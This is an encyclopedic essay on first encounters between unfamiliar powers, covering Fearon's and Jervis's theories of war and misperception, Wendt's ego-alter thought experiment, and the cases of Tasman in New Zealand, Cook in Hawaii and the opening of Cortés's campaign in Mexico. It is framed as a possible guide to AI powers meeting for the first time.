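# First encounters between unfamiliar powers, and how far they serve as a guide to AI powers meeting for the first time

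## What it means to lack a shared strategic frame

A first encounter is the opening period of dealings between two powers with little or no earlier experience of each other. Well-known cases include the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman's meeting with Māori in New Zealand in 1642, James Cook's last visit to Hawaii in 1779, the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century, and Matthew Perry's arrival in Japan with an American squadron in 1853. The British invasion of Zululand in 1879 and the Italian war in Ethiopia that ended in 1896 are similar, although the two sides had dealt with each other before, because the invaders badly misjudged how well their opponents could fight.

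Historians and political scientists study first encounters between unfamiliar powers to learn who misread whom, and whether better information would have changed the outcome. Writers on artificial intelligence use some of the same cases, because advanced AI may create new powers (states, companies, or AI systems that bargain and compete for themselves) that would have to deal with one another with little shared history.

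### Four things that two sides need to agree on

A strategic frame is the set of assumptions two sides share about who the players are, what each wants, what each can do, and what their moves mean. Two old rivals who quarrel over a province usually have one. Each knows who rules the other country, roughly what that ruler wants, how large his army is, and what it means when he recalls his ambassador. The frame also includes conventions, which are rules for reading signals or conducting war that work only because both sides know and follow them. A white flag, for example, protects its bearer only if the other side knows what it means.

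Any of the four parts can be missing, even among people who know each other fairly well. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), collects several cases. In 1918 the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly with the foreign minister, Motono, who belonged to the minority of Japanese leaders in favour of doing so. The Allies had the players wrong because they mistook one faction for the government. In the same year, neither the Allies nor the new Bolshevik government in Russia could understand what the other wanted. Jervis adopts the diplomat and historian George Kennan's explanation that people absorbed in their own contest can hardly believe that anyone cares more about a different one.

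*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), describes a mistake about what the other side can do. In 1904, Russian leaders thought their forces would almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff, who knew his own army far better, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Jervis gives an example of a mistake about what moves mean. On 27 November 1941, ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington sent General Short a message there telling him to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, whose main worry was sabotage, thought the message was about sabotage, even though he and the sender served the same government and spoke the same language.

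Strangers may lack all four parts at once, and may not know which ones they lack.

### Why two sides fight when a deal would serve both better

How much harm the lack of a shared frame does depends on why wars happen. Fearon starts by asking why two sides fight when war is costly and both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of land or power the war ends in.

His model makes the puzzle precise. Suppose A and B dispute something divisible worth 1, and let x be A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p; otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B, who gets 1 − x, prefers peace if x is below p + b. Both therefore prefer any division with x between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is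 the bargaining range, and its width is a + b.

For example, if A would win with probability 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A should accept anything above 0.5, and B should be willing to concede anything below 0.7.

The assumptions behind this are fairly mild. There must be some true probability that A would win, neither ruler can be risk-seeking, and the prize must be divisible. Fearon thinks the last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because states can usually add payments or concessions on other matters, though he concedes that leaders often fail to do so in practice. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, began with a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody considered having the two candidates take turns.

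Now suppose the two sides disagree about the odds. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and so demands at least 0.7. B puts A's chance at only 0.3 and so concedes at most 0.4. No division satisfies both, and they fight. If the true figure is still 0.6, the range from 0.5 to 0.7 still exists, but neither side recognizes it. A would reject a share of 0.6 as too small, and B would reject it as too large. More generally, no division satisfies both sides when A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than a + b. Here the estimates differ by 0.5 and the costs add up to only 0.2. The lower the costs of war, the smaller the disagreement needed to cause one.

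### Where the disagreement comes from

Two sides can reach such different estimates for several reasons, and the reason determines how much talking can help.

One possibility is private information, which one side has about itself and the other lacks, such as the size of its reserves or how long its people will put up with a war. The two sides still share a model of the situation, because they agree on which facts are relevant and each is only missing some that the other could supply. Fearon argues that if they pooled what they know, rational leaders would converge on a single estimate and see the bargaining range.

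Two sides often cannot pool what they know about their own strength and resolve, because each also wants a good bargain. Suppose A would moderate its demands on hearing that B will fight. Then B does best to say that it will fight whether or not this is true, so A learns nothing from hearing it. To be believable, a signal must carry a burden or risk that a weaker or less determined sender would not accept. Mobilising troops is the classic example, but it also makes war more likely. In 1904 the Japanese had the further problem that their best evidence was their plan. The Russians had no reason to trust a claim that Japan's soldiers were good, and explaining how Japan intended to win would have ruined its chances of winning that way.

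The two sides may instead have differing priors, meaning starting beliefs that differ for reasons other than access to different information. Both may know exactly how many men and guns each side has, but one believes that a determined charge overruns guns, because its own wars have always gone that way, and the other believes the opposite. They can share all their information and still disagree. Their beliefs are likely to converge only after an event that both accept as evidence, which may well be a battle between them.

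Fearon leaves differing priors out of his main account. He follows John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information must reach the same conclusion, so any remaining disagreement is a sign of limited rationality. But he does not dismiss differing priors. If leaders treated an opponent's firmness as evidence of hidden strength, diplomatic records should show them lowering their estimates of their chances of victory during a crisis. Fearon knew of no clear instance, though leaders revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight all the time. Later writers have taken the idea further, and *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2024) lists excessive optimism on both sides as an explanation of war in its own right. The assumption of common priors looks especially doubtful for strangers. Harsanyi's argument applies to people with the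 same information, but two societies that have never met have drawn their ideas of war from entirely separate histories.

The remaining possibility is that one side has never conceived of the true explanation. Suppose islanders see a strange ship and think its crew are traders with probability 0.7 and raiders with probability 0.3. Whatever the visitors say or do, the islanders can only shift probability between those two explanations. If the visitors are in fact surveying the island for a king who intends to rule it and send settlers, no amount of evidence will lead the islanders to that explanation, because they have not considered it.

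The lack of a shared strategic frame is the hardest kind of ignorance to cure by talking. When one side has private information, the other at least knows what to ask, and when the two sides have different priors, they can name the point on which they disagree. Here the islanders don't know what to ask, and the visitors may see no need to explain something that every ruler at home takes for granted. Even a truthful explanation may not help, since the islanders would have to translate "our king claims this land" into ideas they already have, and could reasonably take it for a boast or a greeting.

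Jervis distinguishes between lacking a concept completely, knowing it but thinking it describes nothing real, and accepting it but thinking it does not apply at the moment. British and French statesmen in the 1930s made the last kind of mistake, because they knew that a leader like Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. A complete lack takes the most mental reorganisation to repair, and Jervis says it can occur "in the meeting of two dissimilar systems". His example is China in the mid-nineteenth century, whose image of the Western world was badly wrong and changed very slowly.

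But Jervis adds that learning need not be slowest when something is completely new. Someone who faces it may react so inappropriately that they soon notice something is wrong. And a person who has recognised the new thing once will recognise it much faster the next time. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades. The subjects needed long exposures to identify the first trick card, and much shorter ones after that. A society in a first encounter can benefit from this only if it survives its first mistake in a condition to use the lesson.

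### Wars in which nobody misreads anything

Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. The causes discussed so far all involve some failure of knowledge, but a commitment problem can arise even when both sides understand the situation perfectly.

The clearest version concerns shifting power. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year, each values a share next year at nine tenths of the same share this year, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever. Keeping it forever is worth 10. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but from next year on it would win with probability 0.8. Fighting a war reduces each side's payoff by 1.

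If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A will use its new strength to demand 0.9 of the prize every year, the most B would give up rather than fight at those odds. Even if A gives B the whole prize this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to B, so B attacks. Both would prefer an arrangement in which A took 0.3 and B took 0.7 every year forever, which would be worth 3 to A and 7 to B, against 2 and 6 from war. But nothing would make A stick to it after the balance had shifted, and B knows that. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears that A will attack.

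A first-strike advantage can have a similar effect. Take costs of 0.1 each again, and suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will hold back only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no division removes the temptation for both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that cases with no acceptable division are common, and thinks first-strike advantages usually just narrow the bargaining range and make other problems worse.

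The third version, in which the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, is perhaps the most relevant to strangers arriving by sea. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more. A newcomer who asks for a harbour or a plot of land for a fort puts his hosts in the same position, even if he sincerely wants nothing more.

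Whether better information would have prevented a war depends on which explanation applies. If the war came from a misreading, accurate knowledge would have revealed a deal. If it came from a commitment problem, accurate knowledge might have made the weakening side fight sooner. Fearon points out that preventive war happens partly because the two sides agree about how power will shift. Real wars can involve both problems. He thinks that in 1914 German fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

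### Reading strangers

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems that the word "misperception" can cover. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception, in their narrower sense, is imperfect observation of what the adversary does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived, or about how far the adversary currently trusts you. They illustrate the terms with Athens and Sparta. The Spartans might be unsure whether the leaders of Athens truly want to dominate the Peloponnese, which is mistrust. An Athenian commander or ally might act more aggressively than Athens intended, and the Spartans might take this for Athenian policy, which is misperception. Misunderstanding arises if the Athenians build ships merely to maintain the status quo and assume that the Spartans see it that way, when in fact the Spartans are alarmed.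 This is dangerous because the Athenians do not know that they have anything to explain.

Mistrust alone can cause a war that nobody wants. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a game in which each player chooses between a peaceful and a hostile act. Normal players like mutual peace best, but each fears that the other may be a "bad" type who always strikes. For a normal player, mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual conflict is worth 0. Suppose that striking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.5 and being struck while peaceful is worth −1. A normal player will then strike if he puts the chance of facing a bad type above one in three. If only one player is that suspicious but the other knows it, both will strike.

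The players in this game share a lot of knowledge. They know what the possible types are, which acts are hostile, and even how suspicious the other side is. Fearon's model of private information also assumes shared knowledge. A does not know B's costs but does know the range of costs B might have and how likely each one is. Both models deal with uncertainty within a shared frame, so they describe first encounters well only to the extent that the parties have already worked out what game they are in.

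Jervis is more useful for the earlier stage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky remark that what he calls misperception is mostly what they call mistrust. His article sets out fourteen hypotheses about how decision-makers misread other states, and about half apply directly to strangers. The basic one is that people fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. Much of the information in a first encounter is ambiguous, but confidence could be high or low. A visitor who knows he is ignorant may keep a more open mind than one who is convinced he has met this sort of people before.

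The Pearl Harbor message illustrates another of the hypotheses, that misunderstanding is likely when sender and receiver have different background concerns and each assumes the other shares his own. Two further hypotheses are that people overestimate how hostile others are, and how centralised, disciplined and coordinated they are. The second error arises because we know the muddle and bargaining behind our own decisions but see only the results of the other side's, and we invent a plan to explain them. Between strangers, a theft by one man could look as if his chief had ordered it.

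People who do not want to hide their intentions also tend to assume that others see those intentions correctly. They rarely consider that others may be reacting to a much worse picture of them. Jervis suggests it is even harder to grasp that an opponent may not care about the issue that seems vital to you, and may be pursuing different aims altogether.

Jervis offered all of this as hypotheses, which he supported with laboratory studies and well-chosen episodes from diplomatic history but did not test systematically. Nearly all the episodes involve modern governments with embassies and intelligence services, and it seems a fair guess that people without those would do worse. He also warns against treating suspicion as simply a mistake. If wrongly trusting an aggressor would do much more harm than an unnecessary arms race, a government may be right to lean towards suspicion even though it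 will usually be wrong about the other side's plans.

### Ego, alter and the alien visitors

That trade-off is central to a famous thought experiment in Alexander Wendt's *Anarchy is What States Make of it* (1992). Realists, who stress power and self-help in international relations, hold that states have to fend for themselves because no world government protects them. Wendt argued that the absence of a world government does not by itself make states suspicious or selfish. If they become so, it is because of how they treat each other. To show this, he imagined a point before they had any dealings with each other.

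Wendt imagines two actors, "ego" and "alter", meeting for the first time. Both want to survive and have some material strength. Neither has any inner drive for power, glory or conquest, and they have no history of harming each other. Realists, he says, would probably advise each to assume the worst, since a mistake could be fatal. He replies that the worst is possible in everyday life too, and that society would be impossible if people always acted on that possibility. People act instead on what is probable, which they judge from what others do.

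One party, ego, makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down its arms. The other, alter, has to guess what this means from the gesture's physical qualities and from what alter itself would mean by it. Alter responds, ego interprets the response, and each round adds to what they expect of one another. If they keep threatening each other, they will end up in the distrustful world that realists describe, but they may avoid it if they keep reassuring each other.

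Wendt uses a visit from aliens as his example. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as a threat. If they came in a single ship and seemed to be saying that they came in peace, we would feel reassured and probably try to reassure them in turn. We would be very alert in either case, but we would not attack before they had done anything, if only to avoid making a dangerous enemy.

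There are at least two problems with this. One follows from Fearon's argument about talk. Aliens planning an invasion would also say that they come in peace, so saying so is weak evidence. Sending only one ship is better evidence, provided we can tell that there are no others behind it. The other problem is that alter may misread the gesture. Asking "what would I mean by this?" works well between people who share conventions, which strangers by definition do not. Wendt partly admits this when he says that the aliens may not take our reassuring gesture as reassuring.

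High stakes also support the realist argument. John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, starts from the assumption that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Wendt can grant this and still say that uncertainty is no reason to expect the worst. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game shows that the disagreement is really about how much a state loses if it is struck while peaceful. When it lost 1, striking was justified only if the chance of facing a bad type was at least one in three. If it loses 9.5, a chance of one in twenty is enough. Worst-case thinking is therefore sensible when the first attack could destroy a society, but needlessly destructive when the society could survive the attack and learn from it.

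Wendt concedes that if there are only two actors and one is a predator, the other must defend itself "or pay the price". With many actors, the outcome depends on when the predator appears. Right after the first encounter, it will find each of the others alone, but if they have already come to see their security as a shared concern, they may defend themselves together.

The political scientist Erik Ringmar (2020), in *Constructivism and 'First Encounters'*, argues that both the story told by constructivists such as Wendt and the realist one are "just-so stories" with the conclusion built in, because "by manipulating the starting-point we can always get the outcome we want." This seems right as far as it goes. Wendt removes greed and past grievances from his actors and finds that they need not fight, while a realist who starts with actors who fear sudden death finds that they must. It is worth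 knowing what follows from each set of premises, but neither story is evidence of how often its premises hold.

Ringmar collects landings, from Vasco da Gama's in southern Africa to the First Fleet's in Australia, at which the two sides danced with each other, often before any trading or other business. He concludes that Wendt is wrong to treat gestures only as signs from which each side works out the other's intentions, because people who move together get to know each other without needing to interpret anything. But Ringmar picked this small set of cases to make a point, and the accounts come largely from European journals. Dancing by one side alone could also fail. When Columbus had some of his crew dance off Trinidad in 1498 to draw a canoe closer, the men in it answered with arrows. Ringmar himself stresses that the good mood of the shared dances did not last, and that the dancing stopped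 when the visitors settled and began to govern. Evidently the two sides could get along at first without either knowing what the other wanted with the land.

Thought experiments and a few friendly landings cannot show whether first encounters usually begin well and go wrong later. Wendt noted in a footnote that states have "discovered" each other throughout history, and that a systematic study of first contacts would be interesting.

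## Meetings on the shore: Tasman in New Zealand, 1642, and Cook in Hawaii, 1779

Tasman and Cook each arrived with two ships and no army, needing little more than water, fresh food and a safe anchorage. Their meetings with Māori and Hawaiians come about as close as real cases do to the situation Wendt imagined, in which two parties with no quarrel have little to go on except each other's gestures. Both meetings ended in killing, and because there was so little to fight over, it is easier to see how much harm misread signals can do by themselves.

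### Golden Bay, 18 and 19 December 1642

The Dutch East India Company sent Tasman from Batavia, now Jakarta, to look for an unknown southern continent and a sea passage to Chile. Nearly everything we know about his meeting with Māori comes from Dutch sources, above all *The Journal of Abel Jansz Tasman* (online edition, 2004). He sighted the South Island on 13 December. Two days later he wrote that the people there could not have any boats, because he had seen none.

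On the afternoon of the 18th Tasman sent two small boats ahead to find an anchorage and water. The Heemskerk and the Zeehaan anchored at sunset. About an hour later the crews saw lights on shore and four canoes, two of which came towards them. The men in the canoes called out in what Tasman described as a rough, hollow voice. The Dutch could not understand a word, but they shouted back. The canoes came no nearer than a stone's throw, and someone in them blew several times on an instrument that sounded to Tasman like a Moorish trumpet. He ordered a sailor who could play the trumpet a little to answer with some tunes, and the officers of the Zeehaan had their second mate, a former trumpeter, do the same. The two sides went on like this until it was nearly dark and the canoes left. Tasman doubled the watch and had muskets, pikes and cutlasses laid ready.

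The next morning thirteen men approached in a canoe and called out again. The Dutch had a word list, but it was for the languages of the Solomon Islands. They held up white linen and knives and signalled to the men to come aboard. The men stayed where they were and eventually paddled home. Tasman's officers then met on the Heemskerk and decided to take the ships closer to shore, partly because "these people apparently sought our friendship".

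Before the ships had moved, seven more canoes left the shore. One went behind the Zeehaan, and another stopped between the two ships. The skipper of the Zeehaan, who was still on the Heemskerk, sent a boat across to warn his mates not to let too many visitors on board. As the boat returned, the canoe between the ships rammed it. A man in the canoe thrust a blunt pike into the neck of the quartermaster, Cornelis Joppen, and knocked him overboard, while others attacked the crew with clubs and paddles. Three of the Dutch died at once and a fourth was mortally wounded. Joppen and two others swam to safety. The attackers took one of the bodies and got out of range before the Dutch guns could hit them.

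Tasman gave up hope of water or friendship and set sail. As he left, eleven of the twenty-two canoes near the shore came towards the ships. The Dutch fired, and a man holding a small white flag in the largest canoe fell. It is hard to know what he meant by the flag. The Prow's *The first meeting*, a local history of the encounter, suggests it may have been a sign of peace. But he can hardly have known the European convention, and Tasman's own ships used a white flag to call officers from one ship to the other. After another council, the Dutch resolved to consider "the inhabitants of this country as enemies", and named the place Murderers' Bay.

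### What the horn may have meant

The usual explanation is that the men in the canoes were performing a ritual challenge and blowing a shell trumpet, and that the Dutch unknowingly accepted when Tasman's trumpeters replied as a party willing to fight would have done. Bibliolore's *Not a universal language* (2010), following an essay by Martin Lodge, gives a strong version, in which the men in the first canoes meant to invite the strangers to fight and were probably performing a haka, a ritual war chant.

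The Dutch may also have fired a cannon that evening. NZHistory's *First contact between Māori and Europeans* draws on an account by the ship's barber-surgeon, who reported the shot and wrote that the people in the canoes then "began to rave terribly", blew a horn and went back to land. Tasman's journal entry mentions the trumpets but no cannon. The museum at Waitangi Treaty Grounds, where Māori chiefs first signed a treaty with the British, suggests that the shouts, trumpets and gunfire together must have sounded like a challenge in return. But it also notes that Māori used the shell trumpet to announce, warn and welcome, so we can't tell from the instrument alone what the players meant.

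We cannot check any of this against a Māori account of their reasons. According to NZ Herald's *First contact violence linked to food*, the story was lost because rival tribes destroyed Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri, the people who lived around the bay, before the twentieth century. Historians and archaeologists have instead proposed many possible motives, based on what they know of the place and of Māori life in general.

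The Prow collects several possible explanations for the Māori attack on Tasman's men. Māori may have taken the pale strangers for patupaiarehe, fair-skinned ghosts or fairy folk who carried off women and children, and blown trumpets to scare them away. Ngāti Tūmatakōkiri had themselves taken the area from other tribes and suffered repeated raids in revenge, so they would have been on guard against any strange fleet. The ships had also anchored near the cave of a taniwha, a dreaded supernatural creature, and people may have feared that the visitors would wake it. Finally, stories of how Europeans treated Pacific islanders may have reached New Zealand and prompted a pre-emptive strike.

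Ian Barber, an archaeologist at the University of Otago, thinks Māori attacked Tasman's crew to protect their food. In Otago Daily Times' *Food fears sparked attack on Tasman crew*, he points out that the Dutch arrived in the middle of the growing season for kūmara, or sweet potato, and sent boats towards the richest gardens in the bay. Surveys of the area have found signs of sustained gardening and large storage pits. People there could reasonably have seen two shiploads of hungry men as a threat to their supplies. Barber's explanation has an advantage over the challenge reading, because it gives Māori a reason to attack no matter what the Dutch had played on their trumpets. It also fits Tasman's next attempt to land, on an island off the northern tip of the country, fairly well. Ships and gardeners both needed fresh water, and the only gardens the Dutch saw there were beside the stream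 where they hoped to fill their casks. Men with clubs shouted at them from the hills.

How close the Dutch boats came on the first afternoon therefore matters. Rüdiger Mack, in *The Source of the First Printed Illustration of New Zealand* (2006), argues that they came within 200 to 300 metres of the beach. His evidence is an engraving published in 1705 that he believes was based on a lost journal by Francois Visscher, the pilot who led the boats. It shows details of the coast that nobody could have seen from further out, and what may be a Dutch boat on a beach. In 1859 a government official, Alexander Mackay, recorded a Māori tradition that placed the clash in a sandy cove near the Tata Islands, which matches another part of the picture. Grahame Anderson, a historian of the voyage, disagrees with Mack. He infers from the depth of water the crews reported that the boats stayed about two nautical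 miles offshore. Mack does not claim that anybody landed, but if he is right, the local people had seen strangers inspecting their shore for hours before anyone blew a horn.

There is some doubt about who attacked. Jenkin (2010), in *Strangers in Mohua 2010*, estimates that the bay supported a few hundred people at most, which seems too few to man twenty-two large canoes at short notice. He suggests that the Dutch may have met a war party or a travelling expedition from elsewhere. The Prow mentions that people may also have gathered for a large tribal meeting or a funeral. If the attackers were visitors, Tasman resolved to treat everyone in the country as an enemy because of the acts of people who did not live in the bay.

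I give the most weight to the threat to land and food, and I think the trumpets made things worse. On every explanation, though, Tasman guessed wrong about what the canoes were doing. The Dutch kept their weapons ready, and the boat that Māori attacked was carrying a warning against letting too many visitors on board. But that is a danger from people who come to trade. This matches Jervis's point that people fit new information into their existing theories. The Dutch were used to people who came out to ships to trade, so they read the canoes' hesitation as shyness.

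Māori had less to go on, and suspicion was a reasonable response to what they saw. Two weeks earlier, in Tasmania, Tasman had claimed the land for the Dutch by sending a carpenter swimming through the surf to plant a pole and a flag. He left them partly as a memorial for the inhabitants, who had not shown themselves and could not have guessed what the flag was supposed to mean.

The attack worked as a signal that the Dutch should go away, and no European is known to have met Māori again for 127 years. Jenkin and others attribute this gap to the frightening reports that Tasman's crew took home. But the voyage was also a commercial failure, and the Company had little reason to return to a coast where it had found nothing to sell.

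Meeting Place's *Clashing Cultures* (2015) suggests that a shared language would have improved the odds of a peaceful meeting, but it also gives a good reason for doubt. When Cook came to New Zealand in 1769, he had with him Tupaia, a high priest from the Society Islands whose language was close to Māori. Tupaia could talk to the people on shore, but there were still several bloody clashes.

### The same gesture in other places

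Five weeks after Golden Bay, Tasman's crew tried music again, at Tongatapu in Tonga. Ringmar describes how they played trumpets, a flute and a fiddle while sailors danced and the Tongans watched open-mouthed. The two groups then traded. The setting was different this time, because the Tongans had already accepted an invitation on board and could see that the noise was entertainment.

Columbus had no such advantage off Trinidad in 1498. About 24 men in a canoe, armed with bows and wooden shields, refused to come close, and they answered his drummer and dancers with arrows. Ringmar thinks they may have taken the performance for a war dance, having nothing else to go by. Columbus had misjudged the effect of his first signal, and he immediately sent a second by replying with crossbows. According to the account on America's Best History, he thought the islanders might otherwise feel contempt for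 the Christians.

Surprisingly, the men in the canoe then paddled over to one of the other ships, apparently without fear, though the admiral's crew had just shot at them. According to *The life and voyages of Christopher Columbus*, an old biography, the pilot there gave a cap and a mantle to the man who seemed to be their chief. The chief was delighted and made signs inviting him ashore. The pilot agreed, but first rowed to Columbus's ship to ask permission. The islanders saw him board the ship that had attacked them, suspected a trick and fled. They had evidently treated the two ships as separate parties, one hostile and one friendly, until the pilot's visit suggested that the ships were working together. Although they had understood his gift without sharing any conventions with him, they could not tell that he was only a subordinate asking his commander's permission.

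At Sydney the early gestures worked. In late January 1788, days after the First Fleet brought the first British convicts and their guards to Australia, local people shouted and danced on the shore and pointed out a good landing place. John Hunter, an officer, wrote that they and the British imitated each other's words and movements. The good feeling faded as the British cleared land and took fish, and in 1789 smallpox killed much of the Aboriginal population around the harbour.

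Governor Arthur Phillip kidnapped men to use as interpreters, among them Bennelong, who learned English and then escaped. In September 1790 Phillip went to meet Bennelong on a beach, and another man speared him through the shoulder. Phillip forbade any retaliation. The historian Inga Clendinnen, in *Dancing with Strangers*, reads the spearing as a ritual punishment for British wrongs, which Bennelong's people then regarded as settled. Her conjecture would explain why Bennelong's people began to visit the town freely soon afterwards. If she is right, Phillip took part in a legal procedure without knowing it, and his restraint happened to be the correct response. That December, after someone fatally speared his gamekeeper, Phillip sent troops to capture or kill six men of the group he blamed, but they found nobody.

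### Cook at Kealakekua Bay

Cook knew far more about his hosts than Tasman had. He had spent much of the previous decade in the Pacific and had visited the Hawaiian island of Kauai in 1778, and some of his officers spoke a fair amount of Tahitian, which is related to Hawaiian. When he anchored in Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawaii, on 17 January 1779, thousands of people came out to meet his ships, the Resolution and the Discovery. Priests led him through a long ceremony at a temple, and people called him Lono, after one of the main Hawaiian gods. Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruler of the island, put his own feather cloak on Cook's shoulders. The ships left on 4 February with plenty of food.

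A gale then damaged the Resolution's foremast, and Cook returned to the bay on 11 February to repair it. This time few canoes came out, and the Hawaiians wanted to know why he was back. Thefts increased, and on the 13th a dispute over stolen tools turned into a brawl. That night somebody took the Discovery's cutter, a large ship's boat, probably for the iron in it.

Cook decided to bring Kalaniʻōpuʻu on board and hold him until the cutter came back. In Tahiti in 1769 he had detained chiefs until the islanders gave up two deserters, and on Raiatea in 1777 he had used a chief's daughter, son and son-in-law in the same way. Each time he got what he wanted without a battle, so he had some reason to think he knew how Polynesians would react.

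On the morning of 14 February Cook posted boats to stop canoes leaving the bay, and went ashore with Lieutenant Molesworth Phillips and nine marines. Kalaniʻōpuʻu had just woken up. He seemed to know nothing about the theft and agreed to come. Near the water, one of his wives begged him not to go, two chiefs made him sit down, and he began to look frightened. A large crowd had gathered, and men were arming themselves and putting on thick protective mats. Cook told Phillips they could not take Kalaniʻōpuʻu without killing a lot of people, and gave up the plan.

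By then word had arrived that British sailors across the bay had fired on a canoe and killed a chief. A man threatened Cook, who fired a charge of small shot at him. The man's mat stopped it, which made the crowd bolder. Cook fired again and killed someone, the crowd threw stones, and the marines fired a volley. Muskets were slow to reload, and the crowd attacked before the marines could fire again. Cook and four marines died at the water's edge, along with about seventeen Hawaiians.

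Cook saw the hostage as a way to bargain over a boat without bloodshed. The people on the beach saw armed foreigners leading their ruler away, then heard that they had killed a chief. Cook also misjudged what the Hawaiians could do, or at least what they would dare to do, since he expected gunfire to scatter them. Charles Clerke, who took over command, believed that the confrontation would not have gone so far if Cook had not tried to punish a man in the middle of the crowd.

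The misunderstandings continued after Cook's death. The Hawaiians treated his body as they would a high chief's, removing the flesh and dividing the bones among the chiefs. When a priest's party secretly brought the British a piece of the flesh, Lieutenant James King asked whether the Hawaiians had eaten the rest. The visitors were horrified, and asked whether that was the custom in Britain.

### The dispute over Lono

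The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued, in *Islands of History* (1985) and other works, that Cook died partly because Hawaiians took him to be the god Lono. Every winter Hawaiians held a festival called Makahiki, during which Lono returned to the islands and war was forbidden. Priests carried his image, a tall pole with a crosspiece and hanging white cloth, clockwise around the island. At the end the ruler fought a mock battle with the god's party, which restored the ruler's power, and Lono departed.

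Cook sighted the islands around the start of the season and sailed slowly round Hawaii in the same direction as the procession. His masts and sails looked something like the image. He landed at a bay with a major temple of Lono, took part in rites that Sahlins identified as welcoming the god, and left at about the right time. Then his foremast broke and he came back when Lono should have been gone. According to Sahlins, this looked to Kalaniʻōpuʻu like a rival returning to claim the land. If so, Cook sent a very serious signal just by coming back for repairs.

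In *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992), the Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere argued that Europeans had turned Cook into a god. They liked to think that people elsewhere took them for gods, and told similar stories about the Spaniards in Mexico. He thought the Hawaiians had reasoned practically. They could see that the visitors were hungry men with diseases, and they wanted allies for a war with the neighbouring island of Maui, so they made Cook a chief and gave him the name Lono, which people could also bear. Hawaiians prostrated themselves before high chiefs as well as gods. The British journals do not mention Makahiki, and the fuller Hawaiian accounts date from decades later, when missionaries were teaching their authors to despise the old religion. Obeyesekere thought Hawaiians deified Cook only after his death, as they did some of their own chiefs.

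Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that Obeyesekere had defended the Hawaiians by making them reason like modern Europeans. He argued that they could see that Cook ate and bled, but nothing in their religion said a god could not. The Hawaiian word *akua* covered many kinds of beings with unusual power, and such a being could take the form of a person. Herb Kawainui Kāne, a Hawaiian artist and historian, also objected that "god" is a poor translation. Sahlins's best evidence predates the missionaries. Several of Cook's companions recorded the name Lono and the ceremonies at the time, and King reported that the men who brought the flesh asked when Lono would return and what he would do to them.

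The two never settled the matter, and later scholars have not fully agreed, although many specialists found Sahlins's command of the Hawaiian material stronger. I think he was probably right that many Hawaiians, especially the priests, connected the living Cook with Lono. It is much less clear that this explains Cook's death. People will fight for a ruler whom foreigners are leading away, whatever they think of the foreigners, and the news from across the bay would have alarmed them in any month of the year. Hawaiians probably also disagreed among themselves, since the priests of Lono stayed friendly with the British after the killing, while many of the chiefs did not.

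The dispute affects what Cook would have needed to know. If Obeyesekere was right, he might only have needed to realise that Hawaiians would treat the seizure of their ruler as an act of war. If Sahlins was right, he would also have needed to know the ritual calendar and his own place in it, and it is hard to see how he could have thought to ask. In either case, the two sides were able to reach a deal. They made peace after several more days of violence, in which the British burned houses near the temple. The chiefs returned most of Cook's bones, and the ships left on 22 February without the cutter.

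## Cortés and Moctezuma: Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Unlike Tasman and Cook, who needed supplies and meant to sail on, Hernán Cortés came to Mexico to take possession of whatever he found. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission, so in law he was a traitor, and only a great success was likely to win him the king's pardon. The ruler he went to find, Moctezuma, governed from Tenochtitlan, an island city where Mexico City now stands. Its people called themselves Mexica, and outsiders later called them and their empire Aztec. The empire was made up of city-states that paid tribute and mostly kept their own rulers.

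The evidence for what each side believed is uneven. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) points out that Cortés's letters to the king are the only accounts certainly written by a participant at the time, and that he was defending himself in them. Other Spaniards wrote their accounts decades later. The oldest surviving accounts in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and most of their neighbours, date from the 1540s. In *En torno a la construcción y conservación del mito de la Conquista*, Pastor (2018) considers the popular version of the conquest, which rests on the letters, too unreliable to keep as history.

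### Gifts on the coast

Moctezuma had posted lookouts along the coast after his people first sighted a Spanish ship in 1517, so Cortés did not take him by surprise. *Defeat* (Clendinnen, 2014), a chapter on the war, dates the landing to April 1519, near what became the town of Vera Cruz. Cortés had about 500 men. A local governor loyal to Moctezuma soon brought them gold, cotton cloth and food, and received glass beads, a wooden chair and a crimson cap in return. Moctezuma also sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", the nearest word the Mexica had for horses.

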